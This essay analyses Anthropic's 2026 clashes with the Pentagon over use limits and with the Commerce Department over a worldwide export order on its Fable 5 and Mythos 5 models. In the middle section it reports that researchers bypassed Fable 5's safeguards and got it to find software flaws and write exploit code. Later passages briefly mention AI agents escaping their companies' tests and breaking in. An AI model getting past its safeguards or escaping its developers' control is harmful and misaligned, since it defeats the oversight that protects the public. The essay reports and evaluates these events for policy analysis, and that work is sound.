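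In November Michael gave a simpler explanation on CNBC. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, so companies that make weapons can't rely on Claude. But according to RedState, Anthropic has permitted weapons development. If so, Michael was describing a much broader restriction than the two Anthropic refused to drop.

### Anthropic's argument

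Anthropic also reasons in four steps:

1. Claude is not reliable enough to choose and attack human targets without a person's approval.
2. AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address.
3. A developer knows its model's weaknesses, and may refuse to sell it for uses it considers unsafe or wrong.
4. Anthropic may therefore forbid these two uses even where they are lawful.

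The first step is a claim about today's technology, so evidence could change it. Suppose a model classifies 5,000 vehicles, 50 of them enemy missile launchers, and gets 99 per cent of each kind right. It will flag about 50 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, so roughly half its targets will be wrong. Human crews also make mistakes, and the fair comparison is with people who have the same video and the same few seconds. Anthropic could strengthen its case by saying what error rate, under what conditions, would lead it to lift the limit.

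A drone that loses its radio link near its target is a harder case. If it can't choose a target by itself, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal, and soldiers who depended on it may die. But if it can choose one, nobody can stop a mistaken attack after the link is lost. Pentagon policy does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. An officer might satisfy that requirement by approving the area and type of target before launch.

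Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare could rule out using Claude for a drone's targeting, even if the drone performed better than a human crew. But a large general-purpose model is a poor choice for a small drone's targeting computer, so the Pentagon would lose little by using other software. The ban matters more for a headquarters system that plans hundreds of strikes, where Claude would be useful and a human could still review each target.

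The limit on mass surveillance rests on a judgement about rights, because even a perfectly reliable model would make such surveillance easier. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but the case for the limit doesn't depend on such mistakes. Anthropic is less obviously qualified to judge questions of rights than to assess its own software.

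The third step is widely accepted in commerce. A chemical company may refuse to supply drugs for executions even where executions are lawful. The government can answer that defence is different, because a country can't defend itself if every useful supplier refuses. That would be a reason for Congress to compel a sale in an emergency, under a law that sets the circumstances and the price, but it is a weak reason to punish one company when others are willing to sell.

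### Location data bought from a broker

Bulk analysis of purchased data is a hard case for both sides. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and brokers sell the records. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Some agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data that anyone can buy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it used such data without a warrant. A bill to require one passed the House in 2024 but did not pass the Senate.

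Suppose an agency buys a year of records for 50 million phones and wants a short report on each owner, covering home, workplace, place of worship and regular companions. An analyst spending ten minutes on each report would need more than 8 million hours, or about 4,600 years of full-time work. If a model could write each report for one cent, the whole set would cost $500,000. These invented numbers illustrate Anthropic's point that AI can remove the limit that expense used to place on lawful surveillance without anyone having to vote on the change.

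The Pentagon's argument is weakest here. If the agency's lawyers are right, the analysis is lawful mainly because Congress has not forbidden it, rather than because Congress decided to allow it. The people in the database will probably never learn of the analysis, so they can't challenge the lawyers' view in court. "All lawful purposes" then means whatever the executive branch believes the law permits. A defender of the Pentagon can reply that the same is true of many secret programmes, which inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees exist to supervise. Those bodies are more accountable to the public than Anthropic is, but they may learn of a programme only after it has begun.

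The case is also difficult for Anthropic, because "mass surveillance" has no obvious boundary. Building reports on 50 million Americans clearly qualifies. But the agency might instead search the same records for 30 phones that had been at both a foreign embassy and a missile base. It would examine only a few people closely, but the model would have to process everyone's data to find them. An analyst could reasonably consider this ordinary counterintelligence, while a civil liberties lawyer could call it a search of 50 million people.

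After critics attacked its agreement, OpenAI announced additional wording in early March against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. This is more specific than a general ban on mass surveillance, but the word "deliberately" still leaves room for an agency to say it came across Americans while looking for foreigners.

### What a contract can secure

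A contract can settle in advance what each side means. It could replace a ban on "mass surveillance" with a ban on using the model to build profiles of more than a stated number of Americans without a court order, and specify whether that covers purchased data. For weapons, it could specify which decisions need a person's approval and how long before an attack the person may give it. Precise terms also help officials who want to obey, because a junior analyst can show the clause to a superior who asks for something forbidden.

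A contract can also reduce the risk of unexpected refusals. The supplier could list what the model is trained to refuse, give notice before changing it, and let the Pentagon keep a tested version for a fixed period. In an emergency, the commander should be able to make an exception without calling the company. The commander could record the reason and report it afterwards to an official outside the operation. This would have met Michael's objection to real-time permission without removing the limit, although Anthropic might have worried that emergency exceptions would become routine.

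Enforcing the terms is harder. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft could act because the data was on its own computers, but it began investigating only after the report. On a classified American network, Anthropic has neither the data on its own computers nor press reports to alert it to a breach. It could ask for audits by an inspector general or by reviewers with security clearances, who would tell the company only whether the agency had kept to the terms. The Pentagon might well refuse, and an auditor inside the government might be reluctant to report a breach to a private company.

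The supplier has few remedies even if the agency clearly breaches the clause. It can end the contract and withhold the next model, but the agency keeps its copy. To sue, the supplier would have to prove what happened on a secret system, and the government could object that disclosing the evidence would harm national security. The people whose rights the clause protects are not parties to the contract, so they usually can't enforce it.

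A contract also cannot stop the government from using its other powers against a supplier. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns after the February orders, and the company estimated it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood. Anthropic kept its limits, but a smaller developer with one large government customer might have given in before the deadline.

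A supplier's limit also applies only to its own model. If Anthropic forbids the analysis of purchased location data and a competitor allows it, an agency can use the competitor's model. Congress could prevent this by requiring a warrant for such data, whichever model an agency uses. The decision would then be made by legislators, whom voters can remove.

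## Responding when a government changes the boundary

A government can overturn a company's decisions about access even after customers have started using a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic by letter, and two models the company had released three days earlier went offline worldwide.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived that Friday at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic says the order took effect at once. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

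Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend all access by "any foreign national". Bloomberg later obtained the text, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints part of it. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

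The letter is better evidence than Anthropic's summary, and the two differ. The letter required a licence and did not ban access outright, although the effect was the same until Commerce granted one. It covered places as well as people, so an American citizen who logged in from Paris might have needed a licence too. "Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national" because it excludes permanent residents of the United States.

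Reports also differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg's report says he gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would deploy the models. Both can be right, because Lutnick named the kind of danger that the regulation requires but apparently gave no facts to show that it existed.

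### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. The researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws, so its fuller account on 30 June was somewhat less favourable to the company.

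Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from anyone, especially not from China, where Moonshot is based.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

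The public evidence favours Anthropic on how dangerous the demonstrated result was, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The evidence is less conclusive on how dangerous the bypass could have become. Someone who gets past a safeguard to do an easy task may be able to use the same technique for a harder one, and Fable 5's safeguards restricted a model that Anthropic considers better at attacking software than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked none of those special abilities. It also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic has reported their view correctly, the department's own specialists thought much better of the safeguards than Lutnick's letter implied.

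### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A developer usually knows a user's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves citizenship, so it can't easily tell a Canadian in Toronto from an American on holiday there.

Business customers make the problem worse. Suppose an Ohio bank connects Fable 5 to software that its staff use in Cleveland and Manila. Anthropic sees requests from the bank's account, but only the bank knows which employee sent each one.

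A quick check would also have made many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people use a model, 60 million of them are foreign persons, and a check classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly. It would let 600,000 foreign persons through and block 400,000 entitled users. Lutnick had threatened civil and criminal penalties, and no sensible company would have accepted that many possible violations to keep one product running over a weekend.

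The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that this could have blocked access to the model for some of the researchers best able to make the needed repairs to its safeguards.

### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. The company then trained a new safety classifier with the government. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

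On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. For four days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. This made sense if officials worried mainly about who the users were, since the government had approved each organisation on the list.

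Lutnick withdrew the rest of the requirement on 30 June. According to DW, he said in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The legal restriction on Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, but Anthropic then kept access narrow by arrangement with officials, so a foreign power company waiting for the model in July may have seen no change. News reports left the model's legal status unclear. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations. But the letter of 30 June, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, says that a licence is "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic also wrote that the controls on both had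 ended, and that it was still coordinating with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad.

### Three legal tools

A government can control exports of AI models by putting them on a public list of controlled goods. A January 2025 rule did this for closed model weights, but the Commerce Department soon abandoned it, so in June 2026 no entry on the list covered Fable 5.

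The department can also notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence, using what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, while a public rule can take months because officials have to publish a draft and consider comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly often, mostly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to particular buyers in China. The June letter was broader than any before it because it covered every foreign person in the world.

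That breadth fits badly with the regulation Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence users in a few named countries, including China and Russia. A worry about Chinese spies is a reason to restrict access from China, and perhaps from places where Chinese agents commonly hide, but it is a much weaker reason to cut off a hospital in Norway. The best defence of the wider order is that a narrower one might not have kept Chinese agents out if Anthropic couldn't identify them.

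Lutnick also relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process. They also asked what would make the department lift the controls, and who would decide. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

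A third tool would be a law that lets the Commerce Department control remote use of a technology. The House of Representatives passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it had not become law as of June.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

The hardest legal question is whether anything leaves the country when a foreign user sends a prompt and gets a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might claim to control.

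The first is the weights. They are the technology itself, so export law fits well when someone sends them abroad or gives them to a foreign engineer in California. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so export controls on the weights would affect some of its employees and not ordinary users.

Commerce could instead treat particular answers as controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions that were necessary for building a controlled cyberattack tool, the instructions might themselves count as an export. This argument is plausible for some answers, but it can't cover a recipe or a translated letter. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) adds that Lutnick's letter didn't name any controlled item that the models were necessary to develop or use.

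The broadest claim is that giving someone access to the running model is an export, whatever the model answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch. Under the regulations, sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States is an export only if there is a "release", and Commerce explained in 2016 that merely being able to see the technology does not count as one. Commerce had also told companies in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

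Commerce could answer that access to a model may give away more than access to older software did, because of distillation. That argument has some force, given what Chinese developers allegedly took from Claude. But the regulations already deal with a similar case. A skilled programmer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country still exempt that version.

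The legal claim is therefore strong for weights, arguable for some answers and weak for access in general. The House also passed a bill on remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked the power. A customer sued over the June letter, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may no longer have a reason to decide the question.

### The executive order

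President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the letter. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary procedure in four stages:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
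3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may get it much later. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the partners, so a developer that follows the procedure can't work out its public release date from the order.

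The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the June letter starkly contradicts the order, in which Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing. That is fair as a matter of policy, but the disclaimer is legally weaker than it looks. It covers only what is "in this section", and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Commerce relied on export law, so the disclaimer did not prevent it from acting. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't sue under it if an agency leaks the developer's secrets.

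National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed three days after the order, directs agencies to adopt the best models and help developers with security. It may affect companies that sell to those agencies, but it doesn't set rules on whom a company may serve.

### A framework nobody could photograph

The administration finished the details of the voluntary procedure on 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official who confirmed this would not describe the contents. Outsiders know about them mainly from people who attended White House briefings.

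Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't define either term clearly. During the review, agencies would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage makes the results more relevant, since an early version may behave differently, but it leaves developers less time to act on any serious finding.

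Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let company representatives scan or photograph the unpublished document, so the companies have to rely partly on memory. The final version had no procedure for reporting incidents to the public. Semafor reports that people in the industry worry that companies left out of the briefings won't take part because they know too little about the framework.

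The framework leaves out open models. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which nobody can reverse. Few companies would give away their best product to escape a voluntary review, but it is odd for a security procedure to place a lighter burden on the riskier kind of release. The gap also covers Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

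### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is about whether companies keep their models under control, and none of the four layers governs who may buy a model.

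Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

CNA (2026) reports that the signatories met officials on 3 December and set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and its board committee "will aim to" meet. Four weeks is little time to find an independent auditor who understands frontier models. The first audits will probably depend heavily on what the companies choose to provide.

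### What is binding

| Measure | Who has to obey it | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule on closed model weights | Nobody, since Commerce abandoned it in May 2025 | Nothing |
| Letter of 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, until 30 June | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | No penalty under the order |
| August framework | Federal agencies, once a developer agrees to take part | No known penalty |
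| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 | National security agencies | Possibly lost sales to those agencies |
| White House Accord and the December deadlines | Nobody, in law | Criticism and lost goodwill |

Only the June letter legally bound a developer, and it has expired. But a company deciding whether to accept a voluntary request will also consider what the government might do next. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared their names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, the administration cleared a wider release on 8 July.

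The Center infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is likely, although OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to stay on good terms with a large customer. The case shows that a voluntary request can delay a release, but it doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. Nobody outside the government will know how voluntary the system is until a developer does refuse.

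### What foreign customers can do

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 in June and sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026). Its employees had done nothing wrong, and Canada is a close ally. The case gave foreign customers an example of what they had worried about for years, that Washington might cut off their technology.

A customer's best protection depends on which kind of order it expects:

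- An order against one model leaves the supplier's other models available. In June, customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8.
- An order against one company makes a second supplier necessary, though it can be another American one.
- An order against all American frontier models leaves a choice between foreign models and weights that the customer already holds.

An invented example shows roughly what a fallback is worth. Suppose a Canadian insurer gains $20,000 a day from using the best American model. An 18-day outage would cost it $360,000, or only $72,000 if it had a tested substitute that provided 80 per cent of that gain. If it expects one such outage every five years, the substitute would save it about $58,000 a year on average. That would pay for regular tests of a second model, but not nearly for a model of its own.

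Testing the second model in advance matters in that example because an insurer that has never run its documents through the model may spend most of the 18 days finding out where it fails.

Governments have further reasons to want national capacity, because an outage in a tax office or an intelligence service does more harm than lost profit. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats American control over releases as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without another state's permission. He observes that within weeks of the order, the US government had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models. The order was only part of the reason, since the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic. The use of export law should worry foreign governments more, because they would remain exposed to it even if Washington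 dropped the voluntary system.

Most countries cannot become fully independent of American AI, because training a leading model costs too much and the United States controls advanced chips. A middle-sized country could more cheaply run an open-weight model on domestic computers, train staff to adapt it, and reserve it for services that must not stop. The country would still use American models for most work and accept some disruption if it lost access to them.

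Allied governments could also ask for a promise of notice. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the June letter made no exception for British users. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework, and Conner listed sharing models with foreign governments among the questions still open in October. If the framework limits such sharing, allied testers may see new models later than they do now, and Washington would lose the benefit of their findings.

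### When the other supplier is China

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious substitute for a customer that fears a US order restricting access, but the Chinese government can change its rules too. Its draft export rules include a size threshold, so Moonshot could need official approval to offer a successor to Kimi K3 abroad if the new model is as large as K3.

Such a rule would affect foreign customers less abruptly than the American letter did. Customers that had already downloaded Kimi K3 would keep a working model whatever Beijing decided, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access in an evening. Kimi K3's customers would lose only later versions and fall behind gradually, which would give them time to change supplier. A bank that cares mainly about continuity might reasonably prefer the risk of a Chinese control, but a defence ministry would have to weigh that advantage against the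 danger of a backdoor.

If both governments restrict access to their countries' best models, other countries will have fewer good ones to choose from. That would strengthen the case for those countries to pool money for shared models.

### What a company can do when the letter arrives

One option is to comply. Anthropic withdrew both models, though it objected publicly the same evening. Complying kept the company within the law and let it keep talking to the officials who could lift the order. But Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its newest products, shortly after filing for a public share offering. It also lost some of its foreign customers' trust, which may take longer to recover than the revenue.

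A company can try to **narrow the order** by asking for exemptions and offering a technical fix. Both worked for Anthropic, but in return the government got to approve which organisations regained Mythos 5 first. The company also promised officials earlier access to important new models, dedicated staff and computing power for their tests, and faster warnings about bypasses. Some of these promises are good security practice, but a company under an export ban has little room to refuse demands that are not.

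A company can contest the change in court. Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, though it would have had respectable arguments, since the weakest part of Commerce's case was the claim that access is an export. But Anthropic had waited 17 days for a preliminary order in its dispute with the Pentagon, and an equally quick victory in June would have come at about the time negotiations succeeded anyway. The suit would also have been its third against the same administration within four months, and judges often defer to the government on national security. Suing makes more sense when the government refuses to negotiate, or when the company wants a ruling that will protect it next time.

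**Companies can prepare nationality controls beforehand.** Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Anthropic changed its privacy policy in June to let it collect citizenship data, according to Mondaq (2026). With that data, it could have kept Fable 5 running for many Americans. But checking passports for hundreds of millions of people is expensive, drives away users who value their privacy, and creates a database that criminals and foreign spies would want to steal.

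Preparation may also make another order more likely. In June the government's action hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave officials a strong reason to settle. If Anthropic could have cut off only foreign customers, most of the complaints would have come from people who can't vote in American elections, and officials would have had less reason to settle.

A reasonable compromise is to collect nationality data only where the danger justifies it. A developer could verify every user of a restricted model such as Mythos 5, as it largely does already, and ask business customers to make sure they can separate foreign staff from other users if an order requires it. For a public chatbot, it could keep an older model ready as a replacement. It should also decide beforehand who will receive an order that arrives on a Friday evening and which officials to call. In its first reply,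 the developer should ask in writing what evidence supports the order and what would end it.

### Whether the state should have this power

One argument for state control is that a company profits from keeping its model on sale, so even an honest company may judge a reported fault too leniently. Officials can also know things that the company doesn't, such as a foreign service's plans to exploit the fault. Some dangers can't wait the months that a public rule takes, because a model with hundreds of millions of users can do a great deal of harm in that time. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for a legal power to shut models down after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. The power Commerce used in June was different. It limited foreign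 users, which would not have stopped an American company's agents from escaping during its own tests.

There is also a fair argument for keeping the tests secret. People could learn real attack methods from a published benchmark, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them.

This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret much better than it justifies keeping the rules secret. A government can classify every test question and still publish which kinds of ability trigger a review, how long the review lasts and which official decides. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't prepare safeguards before its model reaches it, which defeats much of the threshold's purpose.

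Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it singled out Anthropic's models, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Commerce may have had good reasons, but nobody could compare how it treated Fable 5 with how it treated GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do the same things. A future administration of either party could use the same secrecy to reward a friendly company.

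Sudden orders can also harm security directly. Defenders who used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. Researchers may also become more reluctant to report a bypass if doing so could cause a worldwide shutdown, while a competitor may become more eager to report a trivial one. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. The companies have an interest in low scores, so the government should help set the scale. An agreed scale would at least let officials and developers argue about the same question.

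On balance, the government should have an emergency power with limits set by statute. An order could last two weeks, long enough to contain a real danger, and lapse unless the government showed its evidence to a judge with a security clearance. The developer would learn what it had to fix, and the public would learn at least that an order existed and when it would end. The Center for American Progress similarly wants disclosure and judicial review, and would let Congress overrule an order. A two-week limit would have shortened the June shutdown by only four days, but more importantly, it would have made Commerce explain its reasons to someone outside the administration.
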